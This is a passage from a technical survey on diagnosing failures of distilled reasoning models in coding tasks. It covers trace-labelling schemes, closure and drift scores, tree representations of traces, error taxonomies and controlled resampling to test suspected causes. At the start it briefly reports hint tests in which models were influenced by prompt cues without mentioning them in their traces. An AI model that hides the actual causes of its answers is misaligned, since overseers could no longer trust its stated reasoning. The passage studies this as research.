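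An analyst who blames a failed run on the first false statement in its trace may well pick a harmless one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contain a reasoning error but end in a correct answer. In eight, the error was in a side branch or the model corrected it. In seven, it concerned an additional claim, and in another seven, it was a calculation slip that did not affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of these, the question was how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the frequency of a resonance. The model argued that the resonance goes down because its amplitude falls, and the answer was correct only because the frequency also falls.

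An analyst can conclude very little from a trace that mentions no cause. In the first case above, 15 of the 159 runs that did not mention the comment were still due to it. The risk is greater for inconspicuous parts of a prompt, since the two small R1 students disclosed the metadata in at most 7 percent of cases. A file header, a variable name or an old comment in a codebase could have the same effect in a programming task, although none of these hint tests used code.

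In either situation, the analyst can reverse the hint test by removing the suspected cause. If 30 of 50 programs fail with the comment in the prompt and 5 of 50 fail without it, the comment contributes to the failures whether or not it is mentioned in the traces. If the failure rate stays the same, the comment probably isn't a cause, even if it is cited in every trace.

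## Turning traces into comparable records

Removing a suspected cause from the prompt tests only one explanation for one task. Finding out how a student's failures differ from its teacher's across hundreds of tasks would require closely reading thousands of long traces, which nobody can do. Several research groups therefore convert each trace into a short sequence of labels that a program can count and compare. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the 8B student that DeepSeek distilled from it.

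### From text to a sequence of actions

Both models worked on the same four coding tasks: writing programs for LiveCodeBench problems, predicting a program's output without running it, repairing buggy programs, and translating code into another programming language. This produced 3,376 usable traces, 1,690 from the teacher and 1,686 from the student.

The language models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each trace into spans and labeled each span with one of eight reasoning actions. The last column of the table is for a score explained below.

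| Label | Action | What the text does | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PU | Problem understanding | Clarifies the requirements | Neither |
| SD | Solution design | Chooses an overall approach | Drift |
| IP | Implementation planning | Works out the detailed steps | Neither |
| CC | Code construction | Writes or refines code | Closure |
| VV | Verification and validation | Tests, debugs or checks | Closure |
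| KR | Knowledge retrieval | Recalls and applies relevant facts | Drift |
| MR | Meta-reasoning | Comments on the reasoning itself | Drift |
| AUX | Auxiliary | Supports the flow of the text | Closure |

A program then merges neighbouring spans with the same label, so that SD, SD, KR, SD, VV, VV becomes SD, KR, SD, VV. The merged sequence keeps every change of activity but does not show how long each activity lasted.

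To check the labels, two people relabeled a random sample of traces. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of spans that the humans and the language models labeled the same way, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each used each label. Perfect agreement gives $\kappa=1$ and chance agreement gives $\kappa=0$. The measured agreement was $\kappa=0.816$, which is high, although the paper does not give the sample size.

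People do not always agree this well with each other. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), Huang, Pang and colleagues hand-labeled traces from four models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, using six categories. On a trial set of 92 segments, three annotators reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.790. On the main set of 3,943 segments, two annotators agreed on only 68.6 percent, for a kappa of 0.57. These two had a written codebook and had already discussed the difficult cases from the trial, so many segments probably have no single obvious label.

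Results also depend on how each study defines its categories. In bug fixing, Huang and colleagues labeled 46.1 percent of segments as diagnosis and only 4.8 percent as verification. Yin and colleagues have no category for diagnosis and include debugging in their definition of verification. They report that debugging traces repeatedly return to verification. The same paragraph about a failing test could easily be labeled diagnosis in one study and verification in the other.

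Other researchers use different categories. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which studies DeepSeek's distilled models on a variety of tasks, uses labels such as "deduction" and "example testing". Even the word "pattern" has different meanings. Halim, Teo and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* to mean the complete combination of actions in a trace, and the most common combination covers about 17 percent of traces. Yin and colleagues use it to mean a fragment of the sequence that many traces share. Percentages from one study therefore cannot serve as a benchmark for another.

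Huang and colleagues add that a label describes the text, not the model's computation. A span labeled as verification contains a written check, but the model may not have needed it or acted on it. The page-number trace from the resampling experiments contains many such checks and still ends in a wrong answer.

### Counting fragments, moves and shares

Once the traces are sequences, the simplest thing to count is how many of them contain a given fragment $s$. Yin and colleagues call this share the support of $s$ in a set of traces $\mathcal{T}$:

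$$\text{supp}(s,\mathcal{T})=\frac{|\{t\in\mathcal{T}: s\subseteq t\}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

If 3 of 4 traces go from verification to planning and back to verification, the support of the fragment VV → IP → VV is 0.75. Each trace counts once, no matter how often it repeats the fragment.

Transition entropy measures how predictable the next action is. For every pair of actions, let $P_{ab}$ be the share of moves from action $a$ that lead to action $b$. Then

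$$H(P)=\sum_a\pi_a\Big(-\sum_b P_{ab}\log_2P_{ab}\Big),$$

where $\pi_a$ is the long-run share of steps spent on action $a$ if a sequence follows these probabilities indefinitely. If design always leads to verification, the term in brackets for design is 0. If it leads to verification half the time and to planning half the time, the term is 1. The teacher's lowest value was 1.690, for predicting program output, which is about as unpredictable as a choice among three equally likely next actions.

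The closure share and the drift share ignore order. With $n_c$ for the number of spans labeled $c$, and $n$ for the number of all spans in the trace, they are

$$C=\frac{n_{VV}+n_{CC}+n_{AUX}}{n},\qquad D=\frac{n_{SD}+n_{MR}+n_{KR}}{n}.$$

Closure is supposed to capture text that moves toward a finished solution, while drift is supposed to capture text that reopens or redirects the work. The grouping is debatable because every solution needs some design, and an auxiliary remark doesn't necessarily bring the model any closer to an answer.

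The `second_largest` trace from the first section has six spans: a statement of the task (PU), a proposal to sort the list (SD), a check showing that this fails for `[5, 5, 3]` (VV), a decision to remove duplicates first (SD), a second check of the same example (VV), and a remark that the result is correct (AUX). Three spans count toward closure and two toward drift, so $C=0.50$, $D=0.33$, and $C-D=+0.17$.

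This is a good score, equal to the average for the teacher's valid traces, but the program fails. The score is accurate because the reasoning in the trace is sound. The model made its mistake after the closing tag, and the labels cover only the text before it.

The score also depends on where the annotator ends each span. An annotator who treats the final remark as part of the preceding check gets five spans instead of six. Closure and drift are then both 0.40, so the difference between them falls to zero. One such decision affects the score much less in a trace with 30 spans.

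### The student's traces compared with the teacher's

Yin and colleagues labeled each trace valid or invalid. A valid trace is internally consistent and "progresses coherently toward the final solution". Three language models judged every trace three times each, and each of the nine votes was weighted by the judge's stated confidence. Two people decided cases where the leading label had 80 percent of the weighted vote or less.

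The judging process marked 251 of the teacher's 1,690 traces as invalid (15 percent) and 673 of the student's 1,686 (40 percent). The table shows averages over all four tasks.

| Traces | Tokens | Actions after merging | Closure | Drift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, valid | 3,690 | 11.8 | 0.414 | 0.247 | +0.167 |
| Teacher, invalid | 6,609 | 14.9 | 0.241 | 0.391 | −0.150 |
| Student, valid | 4,330 | 16.0 | 0.330 | 0.313 | +0.017 |
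| Student, invalid | 6,991 | 22.0 | 0.219 | 0.464 | −0.245 |

The student's traces generally follow the same stages as its teacher's. In program-writing tasks, 91.4 percent of the teacher's traces and 88.0 percent of the student's contain problem understanding, design, planning and verification in that order, possibly with other actions in between. But the student's traces are longer than the teacher's, by 37 percent for writing programs, 133 percent for predicting output, 22 percent for debugging and 8 percent for translation.

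Roughly half of the overall difference in length arises because more of the student's traces are invalid, and invalid traces are longer in both models. The rest remains when the two models are compared on valid and invalid traces separately.

The clearest difference between the student's invalid and valid programming traces is how often the model loops between knowledge retrieval and design. In this loop, the model recalls a fact or technique, sketches a solution around it, and then recalls another without checking the sketch. The loop appears in 56.4 percent of invalid traces and 15.9 percent of valid ones. A return to verification after planning (VV → IP → VV) is more common in valid traces, appearing in 46.6 percent of them and 19.6 percent of invalid ones.

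Longer traces have more room for any fragment, and the student's invalid programming traces average 14,925 tokens, compared with 8,598 for valid ones. If the knowledge-design loop occurred independently and at the same rate per token in both groups, it would appear in about 26 percent of the invalid traces. It appears in 56.4 percent, so length explains only part of the difference. Length is even less able to explain the result for VV → IP → VV, because that fragment is more common in the shorter traces.

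The averages over all four tasks are harder to interpret. Translation requires more design than predicting an output, so the drift share of the invalid group partly depends on which tasks contributed most of the invalid traces. A threshold taken from the teacher would also work poorly for the student, because the student's valid traces average only +0.017, so many of them must have more drift than closure.

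### Valid traces and correct programs

The relation between drift and invalidity may be partly circular. Yin and colleagues count unnecessary detours among the flaws that can make a trace invalid, and drift consists of actions that revisit or redirect the reasoning. A judge is likely to call a trace incoherent because the model switches between recalling techniques and redesigning its solution. Invalid traces would then have a high share of drift partly because of the judge's criterion. DeepSeek-V3.2 helped with both the labeling and the judging, so the two sets of labels are not fully independent.

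Someone investigating a failure wants to know whether the program works, and the validity label is a poor substitute for knowing this. In the ordinary-prompt runs that Yin and colleagues used for a later experiment, the teacher solved about 70 percent of all tasks and the student about 51 percent. The judges rated 85 percent of the teacher's traces and 60 percent of the student's as valid. If the judged traces were about as successful as those runs, at least 15 percent of the teacher's traces and 9 percent of the student's were valid but led to a wrong answer. The `second_largest` trace would be in this group. All four benchmarks supply tests, so comparing traces by whether the output passed them would have avoided the problem.

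Yin and colleagues also regenerated every incomplete response until they had a full trace and an answer. This removes runs that reach the output limit before finishing the trace, which are also failures. Huang and colleagues kept such runs and counted the missing program as an empty solution.

The regeneration may have made the sample look tidier than the student's normal output. With ordinary prompts, the student later averaged 17,900 output tokens per programming problem, more than the 14,925 tokens of even the invalid traces. The two figures were counted differently, and the first includes the answer, but answers are usually short. Discarding the longest, unfinished traces would lower the sample's average in this way.

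Studies that classify traces by whether their answers are correct, rather than by judged validity, find some of the same signs. *TRACES* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, incorrect traces had more varied types of steps than correct ones. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared traces for the same question so that differences in difficulty would not distort the result. Across ten models and questions from mathematics and science, shorter traces and traces with less reviewing of earlier work were more often correct. The finding on reviewing casts some doubt on the closure score, which rises with every span of verification. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better than either length or reviewing.

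Fang, He and colleagues (*Playing Psychic*, 2026) trained a classifier to predict from the form of a trace whether the model's output on a code task is correct. The classifier's inputs included the trace's length, its mix of actions, and the shape of a tree that a language model built by attaching each segment to an earlier one. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, neither of which is distilled.

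On short Python functions whose output the model had to predict, the classifier was right for 88 percent of DeepSeek-R1's traces. DeepSeek-R1 solved 94 percent of these problems, so always guessing "correct" would have done better. The classifier did beat a constant guess on QwQ-32B's traces from a task that required filling in missing blocks of code. QwQ-32B solved 48.9 percent of those problems, and the classifier was right 79 percent of the time. The form of a trace can therefore help predict whether the answer is correct.

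Which features matter depends on the task. When the models predicted outputs, more step-by-step simulation of the program was associated with more errors. Yin and colleagues would probably label much of that simulation as verification, which would raise the closure score. A high proportion of checking alone doesn't show whether the model is being careful or struggling.

### Guiding and stopping the model

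If the patterns capture something that helps or harms the answer, changing them should change the results. Yin and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they added advice to the prompt that encouraged patterns common in valid traces and discouraged those common in invalid ones. The table gives the results without and with this advice, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Teacher, pass@1 (%) | Teacher, output tokens | Student, pass@1 (%) | Student, output tokens |
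|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 72.5 → 74.5 | 14,900 → 15,600 | 56.2 → 56.9 | 17,900 → 17,300 |
| Predicting output | 55.8 → 58.4 | 1,700 → 2,900 | 44.2 → 49.7 | 3,400 → 4,700 |
| Debugging | 88.8 → 94.6 | 4,500 → 6,600 | 61.2 → 61.7 | 7,700 → 7,900 |
| Translation | 55.1 → 58.8 | 5,700 → 7,300 | 39.1 → 44.1 | 4,200 → 4,500 |

Accuracy rose in all eight cases. The student gained about five points each on predicting output and on translation, but its gains on the other two tasks were only about three problems each, out of 442 and 500, which could easily be chance. In particular, the advice did little for the task in which the knowledge-design loop was common.

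In seven of the eight cases the models also wrote more, so some of the improvement may come from longer traces. Longer traces cannot explain all of it, because GLM-5.1, a model from another developer, improved slightly on all four tasks (by 0.2 to 1.8 points) while writing less. A bigger problem is that no runs received general advice of similar length, such as a reminder to plan first and test the result, which might have worked equally well. Yin and colleagues say that the results do not establish that individual patterns caused the improvement.

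Their other intervention stopped the model when a harmful pattern appeared. Labeling by language models is too slow for this, so a simple program assigned actions from key words as the model wrote the trace. The program ended the trace when it detected repeated text or sustained drift without enough closure. The model then received the task again, with its unfinished trace and an instruction to give only the answer. Yin and colleagues did not check how well the key-word labels match the original ones on unfinished traces. They also could not test the intervention on the teacher, because its interface did not deliver the trace while the model was writing it.

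Stopping the student early cut its token use by 39 to 45 percent. Its accuracy fell by 4.1 points on writing programs, 3.7 on predicting output, 6.8 on debugging and 1.5 on translation. This may be worthwhile for someone paying for tokens, but for failure analysis, the lower accuracy is evidence against treating drift as wasted effort. The debugging loss is equivalent to 34 of the 500 problems, which the student would have solved if allowed to continue.

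The experiment also lacks a comparison with cutting every trace at a fixed point. Huang and colleagues made such a comparison using stored traces from other models. They gave the traces to Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning switched off, and had it write the program for each task. The tasks came from HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, in which a model solves a short Python problem and reuses the solution in a harder one.

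When given full traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen3-32B solved 78.7 percent of HumanEval Pro and 69.4 percent of MBPP Pro. With only the first half of each trace, it solved 79.1 and 68.0 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. Content-based rules that cut the trace when it became repetitive or soon after solution code first appeared did not consistently do better than the fixed cut.

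Qwen3-32B solved 71.1 and 68.1 percent of these tasks with no trace, so they are fairly easy for it. The second half of a trace may matter more on contest problems. To be worth using, a rule based on drift would still have to save more tokens, or lose less accuracy, than a cut that ignores the content, and Yin and colleagues do not show that theirs does.

### Traces as trees

A sequence of actions shows that the model returned to design, but not whether it returned to an earlier idea or started a new one. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace as a tree plus a path through it. Each node is a partial solution, connected to the one it builds on. A leaf, where a branch ends, is one attempt at a full solution. The path, or jump layer, lists the nodes in the order the model visits them and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking.

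One of their examples is a Game of 24 puzzle, where the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12, using each once. Here is a shortened version of how DeepSeek-R1 goes about it:

1. It adds 11 and 11 to get 22, subtracts 3 to get 19, and adds 12. The result is 31, which is wrong.
2. It goes back to 22, divides 12 by 3 to get 4, and adds it. The result is 26, also wrong.
3. It goes back to the start, divides 11 by 11 to get 1, subtracts this from 3 to get 2, and multiplies by 12. The result is 24, and it checks the calculation once.

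The tree has three leaves, so the solution count is 3. One of the three attempts succeeded, for a success rate of 0.33. One of the eleven moves was a check, for a verification rate of 0.09. Zeng and colleagues also measure overthinking, the share of attempts that come after the first correct one, and forgetting, the share of traces that repeat an earlier attempt as if it were new, but neither occurs here.

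Their measure of exploration is jump distance, the average number of lines between one attempt and the next:

$$d_{\text{jump}}=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}d(v_m,v_{m+1})$$

Here $v_1,\dots,v_M$ are the leaves in the order of the attempts, and $d$ counts the lines on the path between two of them. The attempts that gave 31 and 26 share the node 22 and are four lines apart. The path from 26 to 24 goes through the start and has six lines, so the jump distance is $(4+6)/2 = 5$. A model that varied only the last step of each attempt would have a jump distance of 2.

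Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the tree and the path. On 82 test traces with known trees, its output was about 94 percent similar to the correct result. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated these traces from the trees before people corrected them, and it may be more accurate on text in its own style. On real MATH-500 traces, people judged 81 percent of the extractions correct for DeepSeek-R1 and 80 percent for QwQ-32B. About one tree in five therefore contains some error, which matters less when averaging over many traces than when diagnosing a single one.

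To study distillation, Zeng and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and with that model's base, Qwen2.5-14B. They did the same at 32B. Tree similarity depends on how many nodes one must add or delete to turn one tree into the other. Jump similarity compares the probabilities of moving between calculation, verification and backtracking. Both are 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the similarity of each 14B model to DeepSeek-R1.

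| | Tree, base | Tree, student | Jump, base | Jump, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24 | 0.360 | 0.426 | 0.873 | 0.905 |

Distillation moved the student closer to the teacher on every measure. On MATH-500, though, the trees hardly changed, while the moves between calculating, checking and going back became much more like the teacher's. At 32B, the student's trees were still more similar to the base model's (0.745) than to the teacher's (0.716). This suggests that the student learned when to check and backtrack more than how to break a mathematics problem into parts, which fits the earlier evidence that students copy the teacher's use of "wait" and "alternatively".

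The students explored and verified more than their base models, but often a smaller share of their attempts was correct. On Game of 24, where a model can try many combinations, they still solved more puzzles than their base models. On MATH-500, where problems usually have one or two sensible routes, Zeng and colleagues note that a student may do worse than its base model. A student can therefore backtrack as often as its teacher and still be unable to find a better route.

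Exploration can also help or hurt, depending on the setting. When QwQ-32B wrote three answers to each Game of 24 puzzle, choosing the one with the largest jump distance gave 82 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for a majority vote. With another model on small Sudoku puzzles, choosing the answer with the smallest jump distance raised accuracy from 91 to 96 percent. A drift score that always counts redesign against a trace cannot account for cases where exploration helps.

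Zeng and colleagues did not test code, and their method requires defining a partial solution for each new type of task. In programming, the nodes could be design decisions. The tree for `second_largest` would then have one leaf for sorting the list as it is and another for removing duplicates first. The trace ends at the leaf that removes duplicates, but the program keeps them. If the extractor also assigned the final program to a leaf, a researcher could count how often this mismatch occurs in a thousand failed programs.

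## Using traces to diagnose wrong code

Counting mismatches in a thousand failed programs would show how often a model departs from its own reasoning, but not what went wrong in any one of them. Action labels help little in diagnosing a single failure, because a correct check and a false one get the same label. Running the program is a direct way to test many of the statements in a coding trace.

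### Four steps

A diagnosis can go as follows:

1. Run the tests and pick a failing input, preferably a short one. Note what the program returned and what it should have returned.
2. Read the trace with this input in mind and find the first statement that is false for it and that the model does not correct later. If there is none, look for a case that the trace needed to cover but doesn't.
3. Check whether the program follows the trace. The surest way is to write the program that the trace describes and run it on the same input.
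4. Change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and let the model generate the rest again many times. Do the same without the change, for comparison.

The `second_largest` program fails on `[5, 5, 3]`, where it returns 5 instead of 3. The trace contains one statement that is wrong for this input, the proposal to sort the list and take the second element, but the model notices the problem and decides to remove duplicates first. Nothing after that is false. A program that follows the trace would look like this:

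```python
def second_largest(nums):
    return sorted(set(nums), reverse=True)[1]
```

It returns 3, so the reasoning was right and the failure is that the program doesn't match the trace. The faulty program implements the idea that the model had rejected. One test for step 4 is therefore to rewrite the trace so that it proposes from the start to remove duplicates. If the new programs remove them far more often than before, the model was probably copying the rejected passage.

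The program raises an error on `[4]` instead of returning `None`. The corrected version above raises the same error, so the mismatch can't be the cause. The trace doesn't cover lists with fewer than two distinct values, although the task includes this case, so the failure is an omission. To test this, the analyst can end the trace with a sentence saying that such lists need `None`, and compare the resulting programs with those written after a neutral sentence of similar length. The comparison is necessary because the model still has the task in its input and might handle the case in some programs anyway.

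If a repair doesn't make a test pass, the fault it targets may still be one of the causes. For `[5, 5]`, the right result is `None`, but the faulty program returns 5. Removing duplicates without any other change would make it raise an error, and adding only a check for lists with fewer than two elements would still make it return 5. Both omissions contribute to the failure, so fixing just one isn't enough.

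The number of new programs needed in step 4 depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 16 of 20 programs fail with the original trace and 10 of 20 with the changed one. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ programs in each group, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

which is 0.14 here. The difference of 0.30 is only about twice as large, so it could still be a coincidence. With 100 programs in each group and the same failure rates, the standard error is 0.06 and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

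### False statements about what code does

Step 2 often involves statements such as "[5, 5, 3] becomes [5, 3]", in which the model works out what code does without running it. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) studied this skill separately in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*. They gave four models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) a finished Python program and an input, and asked for the result and the reasoning that led to it.

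The 427 programs came from HumanEval+, a set of short functions, and from the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five extreme but valid ones (such as an empty string or a very large number), and two invalid ones that the model was supposed to recognize. Accuracy ranged from 85 to 98 percent, depending on the model, the benchmark and the type of input. The four models together got 5.9 percent of the ordinary inputs wrong and 10.8 percent of the extreme ones.

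Three of the researchers then annotated the failures at two levels. At the statement level, they marked the line of the program where the model's reasoning first differs from what the program does. At the trace level, they recorded why the reasoning as a whole went wrong. The team sorted these reasons into nine categories. The table gives each category's share of the errors on ordinary and extreme inputs, based on 1,400 errors for all four models and 418 for DeepSeek-R1.

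| Category | Example | All models (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 | 47.9 | 53.6 |
| Indexing | Claude expected `range(-11, 0, -1)` to produce eleven numbers, but it produces none | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Misreported final output | Gemini worked out "aaayyyaba" correctly but answered "aaayyyaab" | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Skipped statements | Gemini left out updates to a value inside a loop | 8.1 | 7.7 |
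| Missing verification | Claude took 2,639 for a prime number without checking | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Misread input | A model reads a string or its length incorrectly | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Control flow | Gemini treated two different characters as equal in an `if` condition | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Misjudged built-in function | Claude misapplied Python's `split` | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Hallucination | Gemini claimed that a slow program would exceed its time limit | 2.4 | 1.7 |

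Nearly half of the errors are mistakes in calculating, converting or counting values. Abdollahi and colleagues rank control flow errors second in their summary, but these errors come seventh in their counts. About half of the failures began at a basic statement, such as an assignment or a calculation, and about a tenth began at a print statement.

An analyst can find the first false value with little judgment by adding a print command after each line of the program and running it to record what every variable contains at every step. The first value in the trace that differs from this record is the statement-level error. The same method works for a draft that a model writes inside its trace, if the draft is complete enough to run.

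In code generation, however, a wrong value in the trace may have no effect on the program. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* includes a trace in which Qwen3-14B, a distilled model, tests its function for converting file sizes to bytes. For 1.5 gigabytes, it calculates $1.5\times1024^3$ as 1,990,659,072 instead of 1,610,612,736 and accepts the result as correct. The program only needs to contain the multiplication, which Python will carry out correctly. A wrong value does harm if the model changes a correct draft to match it, or accepts a wrong draft because the faulty calculation agrees with it.

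Abdollahi and colleagues tested none of the R1-Distill or small Qwen3 models. The DeepSeek-R1 column is the closest guide to the R1 students, but they are much smaller than their teacher and may make different mistakes. The researchers prompted every model to write out its thinking and don't say whether they also collected the models' own traces, so for closed models the annotated text may be an explanation that followed hidden reasoning. The paper's tables label the OpenAI model GPT-4o, which writes no separate trace. Readers can still compare a distilled model's trace with a real execution and use the nine categories as a checklist, but they should not treat the percentages as estimates for a student model.

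### Cases that the trace leaves out

Omissions are harder to find because there is no false line to point to. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) found that they were the most common flaw in the reasoning of six models: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Gemini models and QwQ-32B. The researchers took 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python tasks that require software libraries, and classed 14 of the 100 as hard.

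Twenty-one graduate students with a computer science background rated the reasoning, three to each task. They checked whether each step was needed, whether it followed from the steps before it, and whether the reasoning covered every requirement. Of the 600 traces, 44.5 percent were incomplete, 33.5 percent were inefficient (mainly because of repetition), and 7.5 percent had logical problems. The most common single flaw was failing to handle edge cases, which occurred in 32.2 percent of traces.

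One task was to double all the numbers in a piece of structured text, including numbers inside longer strings. The model planned to double numbers and all-digit strings, but its plan had no step for a number in the middle of a string. This is the same kind of omission as the missing `None`, and a test with such a string would expose it.

In another case, the model had to calculate the correlation between scores and grades. The example counts as incomplete because no step checked for missing columns or non-numeric scores. But the paper's description of the task doesn't ask for these checks, so a program without them could pass every test.

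This may be one reason why incompleteness is a poor predictor of wrong code. The rank correlation between completeness and failure was −0.22 on the hard tasks and −0.10 on the others, where −1 would mean that the failures always had the less complete reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning covered 98.9 percent of the stated requirements on average, but the model solved only 34 of the 100 tasks, so most of its wrong programs must have followed reasoning that mentioned nearly every requirement.

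The students also did not read raw traces, which Xue and colleagues considered too long and difficult to interpret. They instead prompted the models to present their reasoning in numbered steps, about six per task, even for DeepSeek-R1, whose interface returns the trace separately. A case missing from six steps might well appear somewhere in a trace of several thousand tokens. The paper's category "claim-implementation mismatch" sounds like the `second_largest` failure, but it covers contradictions between steps, so it does not show how often a program contradicts the trace.

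Xue and colleagues did not test the R1-Distill or small Qwen3 models either, so their frequencies may not hold for those models. *A Study on Thinking Patterns* is more useful here because four of its five models are distilled: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The fifth is QwQ-32B. Two people labeled the models' raw traces for 230 Python tasks (1,150 traces) using 15 reasoning actions, including identifying edge cases and comparing possible solutions before writing code. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B performed these two actions, and two similar ones, in only 15 to 46 percent of its traces, compared with over 80 percent for the other models. When one of its programs fails on an unusual input, it is therefore reasonable to suspect first that the model skipped one of these actions.

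### Changing the suspected cause

Abdollahi and colleagues tried something close to step 4 on a random sample of computation errors. For each error, they wrote a short Python expression for the calculation the model got wrong and ran it to get the true value. They then gave the model this value and the correct part of its reasoning, and asked it to continue and answer again. The number of wrong answers fell from 439 to 181, which the paper reports as a 58 percent reduction. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 155 to 57.

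If the miscalculation had been the only cause in every case, nearly all the answers should have become correct. In some of the remaining cases, the model did not use the correct value. In others, it misjudged a later loop or condition, or made a new mistake. The experiment also lacks the comparison in step 4, in which the model continues from the same point without the correct value, so some of the 258 repaired answers might have been right on a second attempt anyway.

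The tool repair also depends on people who already know the right answer and where the reasoning went wrong. Its success shows that many errors are local and that the model can often finish the task after someone corrects one number. The repair should be easy to repeat on a distilled model, because an analyst can write the correct value directly into the trace. No one has tested whether a smaller model would use the corrected value as well.

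Xue and colleagues had each model retry the tasks it had failed, asking for 10 to 100 percent more reasoning steps than before. More steps sometimes helped, but the benefit did not grow steadily with their number. On the standard tasks, DeepSeek-R1 improved most with about 80 percent more steps, while two Gemini models did best with 50 to 60 percent more.

In one case, increasing the reasoning from six steps to nine fixed a program that reads a data file. The extra steps filled specific omissions by handling missing and empty files and restricting the calculation to numeric columns. Asking directly for the omitted cases would have better tested what caused the failure, since a request for more steps doesn't specify what to add.

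When a model had solved a task, the researchers asked it to use fewer reasoning steps. On the standard tasks, programs often still passed with 10 to 30 percent fewer steps. In one failure, the model went from seven steps to four and no longer considered reading the input file, writing the output or returning its location. On the hard tasks, most models failed with only 10 percent fewer steps, but each model had originally solved just two to five of those tasks.

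The paper also doesn't describe rerunning the tasks with an unchanged prompt for comparison, and chance can have a large effect. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each of 30 tasks will fail about 15 in the first run and solve seven or eight of those in the second, even with the same prompt. It will also fail about half of the tasks it solved the first time. Testing ten different step counts also gives a model ten chances to solve a failed task. The step-count results are therefore weak evidence that shorter reasoning caused the failures.

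In a smaller experiment, Xue and colleagues had o3-mini retry 26 tasks that it had failed and for which the students had found a flaw in its reasoning. In one version, o3-mini received its old reasoning and the type of flaw, and in the other, only the old reasoning. The rewritten steps got nearly perfect ratings in both versions, with completeness scores of 0.99 and 0.98, but o3-mini solved only one of the 26 tasks in each.

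A rater's diagnosis thus improved the written reasoning but did little to improve the program. A label such as "missing edge cases" may be too vague, or many of the flaws may have been unrelated to the failures. A failing input would help the model more because it identifies a case the program gets wrong.

### Tests inside the trace

A model that tests its own draft does part of the diagnosis before it answers. Of the 15 actions in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, writing unit tests had the strongest positive correlation with correct code. The abstract claims that unit tests and partial drafts "strongly support functional outcomes", but the paper itself calls the unit-test correlation weak. Identifying constraints, noting ambiguities and comparing solutions had weak negative correlations with correctness. The researchers suggest that these actions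 often appear when the prompt is unclear, which would make them signs of a difficult task and not necessarily causes of failure.

Task difficulty could also explain much of the result for unit tests. The benchmark, CoderEval, sorts its tasks by how much other code they depend on. The models wrote tests in 40 percent of traces for self-contained functions and in 32 percent for functions that need only Python's standard library, but in fewer than 11 percent for tasks with more dependencies. They also solved an average of 45 percent of the self-contained tasks, compared with 6 percent of tasks that need code from elsewhere in the project.

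The measure of correlation is the phi coefficient, which compares two yes-or-no variables:

$$\varphi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of traces with unit tests and a correct program, $n_{10}$ the number with unit tests and a wrong program, and $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ are the corresponding numbers for traces without unit tests. A value of 0 means no relationship.

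Suppose that unit tests have no effect on correctness at any level of dependency, and that they appear in 10 percent of traces at each of the four higher levels. About 33 percent of traces with unit tests would still lead to correct programs, compared with 23 percent of those without, only because the models write tests more often for easy tasks. The phi coefficient would be about 0.08. Comparing traces within each level would show whether any correlation remains.

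The researchers also changed the prompt to ask for unit tests before the code. All five models solved more tasks with this prompt, but only one to five more out of 230. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, solved 36 instead of 35. Each figure comes from one run with random sampling, and the researchers don't claim that the prompt would always help.

Many of the failures on this benchmark probably originate in the prompt rather than the trace. The standard prompt contains only a function's name, its parameters and a short description, so the model has to guess how the rest of the project works. Qwen3-8B solved 29.6 percent of the tasks with a trace and 27.4 percent without one, while Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better without one. Before searching a trace for an omission, an analyst should therefore check whether the prompt contained the information the model needed.

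The examples also show two complications for step 3. Some traces, especially those of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, contain no code, so the analyst has to reconstruct a program from the plan. Other traces include explanatory text that is missing from the final program, partly because the prompt asked for code only. This difference is harmless, so the analyst should compare what the two versions do on an input rather than how they are worded.

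Sometimes a trace contains a description of a problem that remains in the submitted code. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B's trace includes a remark that its program might interpret a time incorrectly and fail in some cases, but the model submits the program anyway. An analyst can use such a remark to choose which input to test first.

### Turning diagnoses into general advice

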